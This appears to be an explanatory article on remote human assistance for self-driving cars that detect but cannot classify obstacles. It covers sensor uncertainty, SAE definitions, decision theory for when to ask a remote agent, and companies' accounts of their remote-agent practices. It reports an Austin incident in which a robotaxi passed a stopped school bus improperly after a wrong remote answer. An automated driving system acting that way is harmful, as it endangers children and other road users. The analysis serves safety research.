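# Remote human assistance when a self-driving car detects an obstacle but cannot classify it

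## What it means to detect an object without classifying it, and who can help

In remote human assistance, a person at a distant centre advises a driverless car over a wireless link. Companies that run these cars employ people for this work because the driving software sometimes cannot decide on its own how to proceed. Often this is because the sensors detect an object but the software cannot work out what it is or what state it is in.

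Detection means finding that something occupies a region of space. Classification means assigning that thing to a category, such as pedestrian or plastic bag, or to a state, such as signals on or off. An unclassified object is one that the car has detected but whose category or state it cannot determine with enough confidence to act on. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together drive the car.

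### How a car can find a thing without naming it

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, each marking where the light struck a surface. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures how fast the surface is approaching or receding. Neither measurement depends on what the object is, so a cluster of points half a metre high in the middle of the lane is evidence of an obstacle before any software has classified it. A camera records colour and texture, which provide most of the clues to an object's category, but it does not measure distance, so the software has to estimate depth from the image.

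Some perception software divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and computes two things for each. *DSOcc* (2025), which presents a method for camera images, separates the "occupancy state" (whether anything fills the voxel) from the "occupancy class" (what fills it). *Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Dual Range-Voxel Representation* (2026) estimates the same pair from point clouds. The first result can be nearly certain while the second remains uncertain. Suppose the software estimates a 99% chance that a voxel is full. For what fills it, the software assigns 48% to a plastic bag, 41% to a concrete block, and the rest to other categories. If the engineers require 90% before the car may act on a label, the car has detected an object without classifying it.

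A worse outcome is for the software to misjudge an object without flagging any uncertainty. A "closed-set" model can choose only among the categories in its training data. *LOC* (2025) illustrates how such a model labels the voxels of an unfamiliar kind of object as some known category or as free space, so the car has no reason to ask for help. CMU (2020) reported a related weakness in the software of that time, which matched lidar points to a library of shapes although the sensor never sees the far side of an object. It quoted Peiyun Hu, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, as saying, "Perception systems need to know their unknowns." One remedy is a second detector that does not classify objects. The patent *Systems and methods for detecting actors with respect to an autonomous vehicle* describes a main system that sorts objects into classes and a separate one that groups sensor points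 into clusters and treats each as an unclassified object. A patent is not evidence of how well its design works.

What the car cannot determine about an object varies from case to case. For example, a pale lump in the lane could be a plastic bag or a concrete block. The car can detect its position and rough shape, but it needs to determine whether driving over it would do any harm. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually known as J3016, describes a version of this case in which a car stops for something that looks too large to drive over, and a remote person recognises it on the camera pictures as an empty bag.

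The software may correctly label every traffic cone in an odd arrangement and still not work out what the cones mean together. Waymo's *Fleet response*, the robotaxi company's description of its support staff, gives the example of an atypical cone layout at a construction site, where the car may request help identifying which lane the cones close.

The uncertainty can be even narrower with a stopped bus, when the car has detected it and classified it as a bus but has not determined whether its signals are active. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) describes an incident of this sort in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The question for the remote assistant was "Is this a school bus with active signals?", and the robotaxi then passed the bus improperly.

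### What the car can do, and what a stop costs

The most cautious response is to treat the object as solid and stop. If the car always does this, failing to classify a concrete block will never cause it to hit the block, but it will also stop unnecessarily for many bags.

Driving round the object is often quicker, provided the next lane is free. This works for both the bag and the block, so the ADS doesn't need to label either. But driving round the cones may take the car into the lane that the road crew has closed, and American traffic law generally forbids driving round a school bus while its red lights are flashing.

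The car can also wait or creep forward for a better view. Halving the distance to an object roughly quadruples the number of lidar points that land on it. If the car waits, it may see a bag move in the wind, or a flashing lamp light up that was dark in an earlier camera frame. A better view does not resolve every doubt, though. For example, a strange layout of cones may be just as hard to interpret from five metres away.

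The remaining option is to ask a person, called the remote agent here. The agent has no better view than the car's sensors provide, but can interpret what they show. This helps most when the images contain enough information to identify the object but the software has failed to do so, as with an empty bag in a clear camera image. If a lorry hides the bus's lamps from the sensors, the agent cannot see them either.

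Remote assistance matters largely because stopping the car has drawbacks. SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" as "a stable, stopped condition" to which the car comes, to reduce the risk of a crash, when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, where a car can drive without any human ready to take over, but only within set conditions, the automated driving system must be able to reach this state by itself. The car may pull out of traffic or return to a depot, but SAE also allows it to stop in its current path of travel, where it blocks a lane.

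(Strictly, a car that has paused in front of a bag may not be in a minimal risk condition at all, since J3016 ties the term to system failures and to leaving the conditions for which the system was designed. For the driver stuck behind it, the difference is slight.)

Unnecessary stops cause other problems that are harder to quantify. A car that brakes for a bag in moving traffic gives the driver behind little warning, which can cause a rear-end crash. The passengers sit in a stationary car with no driver to consult, perhaps with traffic on both sides. If the car cannot get going again, someone has to fetch it, and Waymo acknowledges that its roadside staff sometimes have to retrieve a vehicle manually. The trade publication AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives the expense and delay of such trips as a main reason for having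 remote assistants.

### Advising the car and driving it

The definitions in J3016 start from the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. It includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, planning manoeuvres, signalling to others, and watching the road and responding to what is there. Choosing a destination or the waypoints on the way to it is not part of the task. Two kinds of remote help differ by who performs this task.

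- Remote assistance is the provision of information or advice, prompted by some event, to a driverless car that has met a situation its ADS cannot manage. The purpose is to let the trip continue. The ADS performs the whole driving task throughout.
- Remote driving is the performance of part or all of the driving task by a distant person in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. The remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS.

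J3016's definition of remote assistance works well when a person gives the car a new path round a construction site, but it fits unclassified objects badly. The standard lists classification as part of the driving task, and the ADS is meant to perform all of that task even while a person assists it. A remote assistant who tells the car "that is a bag" would therefore seem to be doing part of the driving. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, identified this problem and judged the definition insufficient, since companies were already describing systems in which people label objects. The standard's own bag example avoids the problem because the assistant identifies the bag but sends the car an instruction to proceed instead of a label.

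Two years later the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice intended to clear up the confusion between assistance and driving. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". According to the summary in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), remote assistance under the best practice expressly includes classifying an unknown object. The summary matches remote assistance to tactical functions, which happen over seconds (choosing a lane, overtaking), and remote driving to operational functions, which happen over milliseconds (holding the lane, braking for a sudden hazard).

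The consortium's distinction also includes a claim about safety, which is more open to dispute. As AutoVision News explains it, remote driving is safety-critical and remote assistance is not. Assistants have no duty to notice danger and step in, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. On this view, frequent requests are a business problem rather than a safety problem. Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, told the publication that the danger would come from a car that fails to ask for help when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it".

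That seems right so long as the car can check the answer against its own sensors. If an agent says that the cones close the left lane, the car can still brake for a worker who steps into the right one. In the bus case, though, the car asks about the signals because it cannot read them, so it cannot check the reply. If the reply is wrong, the car may still brake for a child it detects in the road, but it will already be passing a bus it should have stopped for. The agent's answer then determines what the car does, regardless of the definitions. Koopman writes in his 2026 slides that all of the many roles of remote assistants have safety implications.

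Regulators have mostly taken the same basic position. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles forbid the remote operator to drive and require the ADS to keep performing the driving task. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which concerns United Nations vehicle rules, likewise treats remote intervention as support for tactical functions. In Britain, however, the national standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) counts even monitoring the road from beyond line of sight as remote driving if it is done "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", so a person who only watches, ready to brake, is considered to be driving.

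### From answering a question to steering

In practice there are more than two kinds of help. Bogdoll and colleagues sort them into levels. At level 1 the remote person does all the driving, at level 5 the person only approves an option the car has proposed, and at level 0 the person watches but cannot intervene. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) groups the published designs by which part of the car's software the person replaces or works with. The table compares the two schemes, with the lightest help at the top.

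| What the remote agent does | What is left to the car | Level in Bogdoll and colleagues | Name in Majstorović and colleagues | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies an object, or marks an area as free or blocked | Planning and control | 3 | Perception modification | Assistance |
| Approves or picks an option that the car has worked out | Everything else | 5 | Interactive path planning | Assistance |
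| Sets goals or waypoints | Planning the exact movement, avoiding obstacles | 4 | Waypoint guidance | Assistance |
| Draws a path and sets the speed along it | Following the path | No clear place | Trajectory guidance | Driving |
| Steers and brakes, while software can override | Preventing collisions | 2 | Shared control | Driving |
| Steers and brakes | Carrying out the commands | 1 | Direct control | Driving |

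The schemes rank object classification differently. Bogdoll and colleagues rank by how much the ADS must be able to do alone, and place classification closer to driving than waypoints are. Majstorović and colleagues expect classification to be the least work for the human agent, who doesn't plan or control anything, but they assume this rather than measure it. The table follows their ordering because the agent's workload is what matters for a short question about a bag.

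The types of help lower in the table require less working software in the car but a better connection. Someone who steers directly needs current images and a reliable link. Someone who sets waypoints can tolerate more delay because the car handles the moment-to-moment control, but the car must still perceive its surroundings properly. With most unclassified objects it can, because the perception software is working apart from one missing label, and an answer from the top of the table may be all the car needs.

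Such an answer can be better than staying put only if it arrives in time. The response time runs from the car's request to its receipt of an answer, including any queue, transmission both ways and the agent's thinking. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it would travel about 140 metres during a ten-second wait. Unless the car detects the object from far off, it will be crawling or stationary by the time the answer arrives.

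The answer must also be right. An agent who mistakes a bag for a block only prolongs the stop. Mistaking a block for a bag is much worse, because the agent then issues a wrong clearance, which tells the car it may proceed when it should not.

A passenger in a stopped car may not know that a remote agent is looking at the road for them, and the driver behind has even less information. If the car then passes a school bus with its lights flashing, investigators will need a record of the car's request and the agent's reply.

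## Theory: when a car should ask, and how much an answer should count

A car can ask about an object only if its software registers some uncertainty. It then has to compare the drawbacks of asking with those of stopping and, when a reply arrives, decide how much the reply should change what it does. These last two steps need only simple probability, but they depend on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is often poor.

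### Confidence scores

Most perception software attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each object it reports. A threshold on that score, such as the 90% in the earlier plastic-bag example, is useful only if the scores are calibrated. For example, predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors in unfamiliar settings.

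In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how closely two detectors' confidence matched their accuracy on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings. They sorted the detections into 25 bins by confidence, took the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct detections, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 8.6 percentage points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the lidar detector.

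Engineers can correct the scores after training. They run the detector on recordings whose contents they know and fit a curve that converts each raw score into the success rate they observed. With a separate curve for each category of object, the gaps fell to 3.0 and 1.9 points, but on artificially corrupted sensor data the same method left gaps of 7.4 and 7.1 points. A correction that also measured how closely each object resembled the training data only reduced these to 7.2 and 6.9. So the scores are least reliable in conditions the engineers did not sample, which is where the car most needs an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

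*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the YOLO family of detectors, which process an image in a single pass, stayed well calibrated in bad weather, while two-stage and transformer-based detectors did not.

Good calibration does not help with objects that the detector misses because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, a missed object has no score. Ordinary detectors also do not estimate their uncertainty about areas where they report nothing, which *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes as a major safety problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work in which changed conditions hurt a detector mainly by making it miss objects, and points out that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate on other data.

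### Objects outside the known categories

A confidence score compares the categories the software already has. Open-set recognition adds "none of these" to the choices. It usually relies on anomaly detection, which scores each lidar point or image pixel by how different it looks from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the software replaces its usual label with "unknown".

Researchers first tested this mainly on camera images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) analyses five camera datasets, including LostAndFound, and one lidar dataset, *Spotting the Unexpected* (STU). *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder lidar test with 12,661 frames from 52 scenes, some recorded at night or in rain or snow. The researchers placed cardboard boxes, ladders, office chairs and similar objects on or beside the road, and also included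 unknown objects they happened to pass. The networks' training data covered 19 ordinary categories and excluded the unknown objects.

The best method, LIDO, uses lidar alone. To flag 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also had to flag 32.7% of the points on ordinary things. A car cannot send requests about a third of its surroundings. Yan and colleagues also ran a test with a threshold fixed in advance, as a real car would need. The area marked "unknown" and the real unknown objects overlapped in about 1% of their combined area.

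Results on STU look better. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) started from LIDO and added information from eight camera images to each patch of lidar data, but limited the resulting change in the lidar features to 10%. The share of ordinary points flagged, again at 95% detection, fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. The cameras account for only part of this improvement, because Zhang and colleagues also retrained the lidar network on STU scenes. REL, an earlier lidar method, already flagged only 11.6%, though it was much worse at ranking the most suspicious points first.

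Even a false-alarm rate of 10.6% is high when the objects are so small. The test contained about 194 million points, of which only 87,499 lay on unknown objects, so the method flagged nearly 250 ordinary points for every correct one. These figures count points rather than objects, so they do not convert directly into requests for help per kilometre. Software that groups neighbouring points and follows them over time should discard many of the false alarms.

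The two papers' results also differ on whether cameras help. In *DriveOSS*, adding camera input to one network made it much better at recognising ordinary categories in familiar scenes, but worse at ranking unknown objects under all five scoring methods that Yan and colleagues tried. Weather may explain part of the difference, since STU contains only clear daytime scenes. The cap in *ReinSeg* may also contribute, because it prevents a misleading image from overriding the lidar.

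### Disagreement between sensors and over time

Engineers can interpret each sensor's data separately and compare the results, instead of merging the data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test on a Volkswagen ID.3 with one model for the camera and another for the lidar. As the car approached a poster, the two models gave conflicting outputs, and a monitor raised a flag when the poster entered the zone the car needed to keep clear. The test demonstrated only one scenario, so it doesn't provide a rate of false alarms or misses.

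Comparing copies of the same network is less promising. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six copies of each detector from different random starting points and merged their detections. The camera version's calibration gap was 9.1 points, slightly worse than a single network's, apparently because the merging step combined small objects that were close together.

If an obstacle's label flips between "bag" and "block" from one frame to the next, the car should trust neither, even if each scored 0.9 when it appeared. Steady agreement between frames is weaker evidence, because a network that mistakes a grey block for a bag will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later, from almost the same angle.

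### Vision-language models on board

Vision-language models take in images and text and reply in words. They learn from far broader material than driving recordings, so they may recognise things that no driving dataset contains. *COOOL* (2024), a benchmark of hazards outside the usual label sets, lets researchers test this on dashcam video. Its tasks included describing the hazard in words, according to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024). A car that could reliably identify and describe such hazards would need a remote agent less often.

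More recent on-board designs are narrower in scope. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on a single high-end graphics card and cut its processing time from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing most of its weights in four bits each. The model outputs only "Normal" or "Anomaly", so it could trigger a request for help but could not replace the human's answer. With a different four-bit format, the model still performed competitively on still images but caught only 10.6% of the anomalies on video, a failure that testing only on still images would have missed.

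*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for a tuned model of similar size, which caught 90.8% of anomalies and classified 93.8% of images correctly. The anomalies in that paper are familiar objects in odd arrangements, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck, so they are closer to the misplaced cones than to the pale lump in the lane.

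*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour instead. A model predicts from video what the car should do, and a fixed rule compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of the inappropriate actions, against 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step. It wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate actions. At that rate, a monitor that checked ordinary driving once a second and requested help at every alarm would make about seven needless requests a minute.

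Language can also help a car detect unknown objects without naming them. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares camera features with text descriptions of the known categories and treats anything that matches none of them as a possible anomaly. *ALOOD* (2026) applies a similar idea to lidar.

### When asking is worth it

Statisticians studied the choice between answering and holding back long before there were driverless cars. In selective classification, a system either gives a label or abstains. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who showed in 1970 that the best rule is a confidence threshold, whose level follows from the cost of abstaining. El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem in 2010 as a trade-off between coverage and risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for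 Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives the definitions. Let g(x) be 1 when the system answers case x and 0 when it abstains. Then:

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv cut an image classifier's error rate to 2%, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among its five best guesses, but only by letting it abstain on 40% of the images. A car with that record would constantly stop or ask for help. A threshold on the classifier's confidence also does little to catch objects outside its categories, so *Know When to Abstain* (2025) discusses methods that combine the threshold with a score for how unfamiliar an object is.

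Chow's rule assumes a known penalty for abstaining, but asking a remote agent has no fixed penalty because the agent may be wrong. Learning to defer accounts for the expert's errors. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing this approach. Under the rule in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system adds each expert's fee to the loss it expects from that expert and picks the lowest total. Uncertainty alone is therefore a bad reason to ask. When the sensors cannot detect a bus's lamps, for example, an agent's answer does little to reduce the expected loss.

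When standard deferral hands a decision to the expert, it uses the expert's answer unchanged and discards the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that when the machine and the expert have different information, a model that combines both sets of information can do better than the best possible deferral rule.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) separates buying an answer from using it. In one example, a weather model follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high, so its forecasts are worth buying once the buyer subtracts the error. The paper's method learns such corrections as it runs, and on four streams of test data it cost less than seven methods that used answers uncorrected. But the method predicts numbers and receives the true outcome after every round, whereas a car that stops for a lump in the road and then reverses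 away may never learn whether the lump was a bag.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and losses are in arbitrary units. A car has detected an object that is solid with probability 0.1. Driving on carries a loss of 1,000 if the object is solid and none if it is not. Stopping carries a loss of 5. Asking adds a loss of 1, and the car then obeys the answer, which is wrong with probability e.

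Driving on has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so without help the car should stop and pay 5. To price the request, take the two kinds of object separately. If the object is solid, a correct answer leads to a stop costing 5, and a wrong one leads to a collision costing 1,000. If the object is harmless, a correct answer adds no cost, and a wrong one leads to a needless stop costing 5. Altogether:

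1 + 0.1 × [5(1 − e) + 1,000e] + 0.9 × 5e = 1.5 + 104e

Asking is better than stopping only if 1.5 + 104e is less than 5, so the agent's error rate, e, must be below about 3.4%. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking is about 3.6, compared with 5 for stopping. At an error rate of 5% it rises to 6.7, and the car would do better to stay stopped.

Wrong clearances account for 99.5 of the 104 units that multiply e, and needless stops for only 4.5, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of all requests, always by calling a solid object harmless. Since only one object in ten is solid, the agent is clearing a fifth of the solid ones. The expected loss from asking is then about 21, more than four times the loss from stopping.

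### An answer as evidence

So far the car has obeyed the agent's answer. It could instead use Bayes' rule to combine that answer with the evidence from its own sensors. If the agent says "clear", the car multiplies its odds that the object is solid by e/(1 − e), where e is the agent's error rate. With e at 2%, that divides the odds by 49.

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to 441, a probability of about 0.002. Driving on has an expected loss of 2.3, less than the 5 for stopping, so the car should go. If the lidar had returned a dense, sharp-edged shape and the car had started at 0.95, or 19 to 1, the same reply from the same agent would lower the probability only to 0.28. Driving on would then have an expected loss of 279, and the car should refuse.

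| Probability of a solid object before the reply | After "clear", with e = 2% | Expected cost of driving on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 2.3 | Drive on |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 5.1 | Stop, narrowly |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 20 | Stop |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 279 | Stop |

Companies say that their cars can reject advice, and the table gives a reason to build them that way. It also applies when a car has no view either way. A car that cannot tell whether a school bus has its signals on, as in Austin, might reasonably start with a probability of 0.5 that they are on. Under the assumptions used here, one reply that the signals are off would not be enough to justify passing.

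The car should not ask if it would stop whatever the agent said. With e at 2%, asking is the best choice only when the initial probability is between about 0.1% and 16%. Below that range the car should drive on without asking, and above it the car should stop or look for a way round.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the agent's error rate as independent of what made the car unsure. In practice, the agent often looks at the same camera image that the software could not classify, and fog or darkness makes it harder for both to interpret. Suppose an agent is wrong about 1% of clear images and 15% of murky ones, and one image in ten is murky. The average error rate is 2.4%, which passes the test above. But if the car asks only about the murky images, the agent's error rate is 15%, and the expected loss from asking is 17 instead of 4.

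A second agent helps less than it might seem, for the same reason. Two independent replies of "clear" would cut a probability of 0.95 to about 0.008, which is still slightly too high to justify driving on. Two people looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, so their agreement would lower the probability by less.

A company also has to know its agents' error rates. To be 95% confident that they wrongly clear fewer than 3.4% of solid objects, it would need about 87 requests about solid objects without a single mistake, or roughly 870 requests in all if one in ten is about something solid. A large fleet could do this, but the company would have to repeat the test for night, rain and each type of question, and find out afterwards what every object really was. The car's own probability estimate also has to be checked. If the car estimates a 0.1 chance that an object is solid when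 the true chance is 0.3, the reply "clear" leaves a risk of 0.9%, which is too high to drive on. Errors of that size are plausible. When Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a lidar detector on corrupted data, the average gap between estimated and true probability was 22.5 percentage points before any correction.

The hardest assumption to defend is that every outcome can be measured on one scale. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable error rate drops from 3.4% to 0.35%. If the collision penalty stays at 1,000 but the penalty for stopping is 50, perhaps because the car is in a live motorway lane, the limit rises to 31%. Stopping can cause serious problems. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand.

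*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the right penalty for abstaining is hard to specify and describes the alternative of fixing the share of cases that the system must answer. For a car, this would cap requests for help, which controls the remote agents' workload but not the danger of wrongly judging it safe to proceed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a paper on robots, avoids setting a penalty by using conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible actions that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The robot can then ask for help whenever the set holds more than one action. The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the ones used for calibration, and someone still has to choose the probability. A 1% error rate may be tolerable if the worst result is a scraped bumper, but not if the object could be a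 person lying in the road.

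## How companies say a request is made and answered

On 3 February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote agents. The companies' replies explain how requests for help work. Whether a car should ask for help depends on how unsure it is and how often the people who answer are wrong, but none of the replies gives an agent's error rate or the level of doubt that triggers a request. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. The senator's office published that reply with letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

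These documents show which tools agents have and what the companies allow them to do, but not how well the arrangement works on the road. The writers were mostly policy, legal and operations executives addressing a politician who had raised safety concerns, so they had good reason to emphasize the safeguards.

Only Waymo reports an outside audit of its remote assistance. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, spent several days at a Waymo site and compared the company's training and practices with the AVSC's best practice. As Waymo describes it, the audit covered whether staff followed their procedures and whether their work counted as assistance or driving, which would not show how often they answered correctly.

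### One request at Waymo

Waymo's 2024 explainer and its letter of 17 February 2026 together describe every stage of a request. Suppose one of its cars approaches a construction site where the cones are laid out oddly and might close either of two lanes.

Waymo's agents do not watch over particular vehicles, so the car's software sends a request when it finds the scene ambiguous. According to Waymo's letter, the car may ask for more context as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. This is sensible if the car's confidence is sometimes misplaced, as it was in the calibration tests. But a second opinion helps only if a contrary answer would make the car stop, and Waymo does not explain how much weight the software gives such an answer.

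Software then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean, while harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent has passed tests to use. A separate Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions, towing and dealings with the police.

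According to Waymo's explainer, the agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software perceives, and can also rewind the recordings. The recordings could show details that are missing from the live pictures. For example, if a lorry has just pulled up in front of a school bus, the agent may be able to find an earlier moment when the bus's lamps were visible. The drawing is weaker evidence because it comes from the same software that could not make sense of the scene, and it will presumably leave out anything the software missed, such as a cone.

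The car and the agent communicate mainly through questions and answers. In one example, the car asks which lane a set of cones is meant to close. The agent can mark a lane as closed and let the car decide how to respond, or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a whole path, which may include movements the car would not normally consider. In Waymo's example of a narrow, blocked street, an agent's guidance helps the car make room for a truck by driving over a private driveway, which Waymo's cars do not usually do.

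The car then compares the advice with its own view of the road. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, which it did. The car can reject a suggested path that it assesses as unsafe, and it sometimes stops even after receiving an answer. Waymo says it checks this behaviour with every new software release.

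The agent now returns to a general pool and takes the next request, which may come from any vehicle. Waymo says the car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. It gives no worst case, and with an average this vague, many waits could be long.

### What the car's own check can catch

All seven companies say their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff on the companies' replies, casts doubt on this because a Waymo car already followed a wrong answer in the school bus incident in Austin.

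The companies' examples help explain how that could happen. Waymo's car waited for a cyclist, and Motional writes that its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path. In both cases the car's sensors detect the hazard that makes the advice unsafe, but in the bus case the car could not read the bus's signals.

If the car refuses every path with an object in it, it will not drive over a plastic bag even after a remote agent has correctly identified the bag. Allowing the agent's answer to override that rule would also allow a wrong answer to override it. None of the letters explains how the software handles this, or claims that it weighs the agent's answer against the sensor evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes.

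Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. The bus case supports this view. He also maintains that all robotaxis have remote drivers. This stretches "remote driver" beyond SAE's definition, but his argument about combined safety doesn't depend on the term.

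### Requests that need no answer

Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. This is plausible in many everyday cases, such as when the vehicle in front moves off or the car gets close enough to interpret a group of cones. As Waymo points out, a raw count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people.

However, "vast majority" is imprecise, and even an exact figure would give little information about the remaining requests. If cars resolve 95 out of 100 requests on their own, the other five are probably the hardest, and those are the ones where a wrong clearance could do harm.

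For at least one type of question, the car waits for an answer. In a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) says that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may cross, and stay stopped until someone answers. Agents usually reply promptly, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 these requests surged and replies took longer.

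So Waymo's general statement covers requests that differ greatly in how much the car needs the reply. A car that sends a request about cones may well have driven on by the time the agent has read it, but the car may depend entirely on the reply if the request is about a dark traffic signal.

### How the other companies differ

The other six companies also say that the vehicle requests help and its ADS normally keeps control. The table compares the details in their letters.

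| Company | What agents may do | Who proposes the plan | Where agents work | What happens without an answer or a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | The agent makes suggestions when the truck asks | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | The vehicle, though agents can also make suggestions | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No details |
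| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop | The car first, then the agent if the plan needs changing | Las Vegas | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and staff may go out to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No details | United States, cities not named | The car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or back, lock or unlock doors, restart systems, and drive slowly as a last resort | The agent can change the car's path | Austin and Palo Alto | No details |
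| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The agent suggests, and the car decides how to act | Several centres in the United States | The car can continue or pull over by itself |

Agents at May Mobility and Motional have the least to do, since they often only need to approve the vehicle's plan. In Motional's example, a car stops in a busy pick-up area and sends its agent information about the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest something else, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. Approving a plan is quick, but a busy agent may be tempted to agree without looking closely.

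None of the six letters describes an agent telling the vehicle what an object is. Zoox's letter comes closest, with an example of an agent assessing the scene. At other companies, the agent may instead receive a request to approve a path over or around an object in the lane. The agent still has to decide whether the object is, say, a bag, but the reply contains only the approval. If the company records only the reply, an investigator could find out that the agent approved the path but not what the agent thought was in it.

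Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned next move. The plan may reveal a mistake that the camera images alone would not, such as a path straight through a row of cones. Zoox also says in its letter that staff monitor the fleet but become involved only when a car requests help. Waymo says its agents do not monitor vehicles at all.

Interiano says Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody responds to its request for any reason. This is stricter than planning only for a broken link, because it also covers an agent who is busy or has left the desk. May Mobility's letter does not explain what its vehicles do when nobody responds, but it says the system blocks expired commands. This matters because a path that was clear when the agent answered may have a pedestrian in it a few seconds later.

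### Moving a vehicle from a distance

Only Tesla says its agents may drive a car directly. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort when every other option has failed. An agent can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). But elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control can start only from a standstill. The system must also check the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any command.

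Tesla says it has this option so that an agent can quickly move a car out of a bad position instead of leaving it to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee. Moving the car this way is remote driving under SAE's definition, regardless of speed.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo does not regard this as remote driving, although the agent takes over some of the decisions about where and when the car moves. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (February 2026) reported the company's statement that nobody had used the tool outside training.

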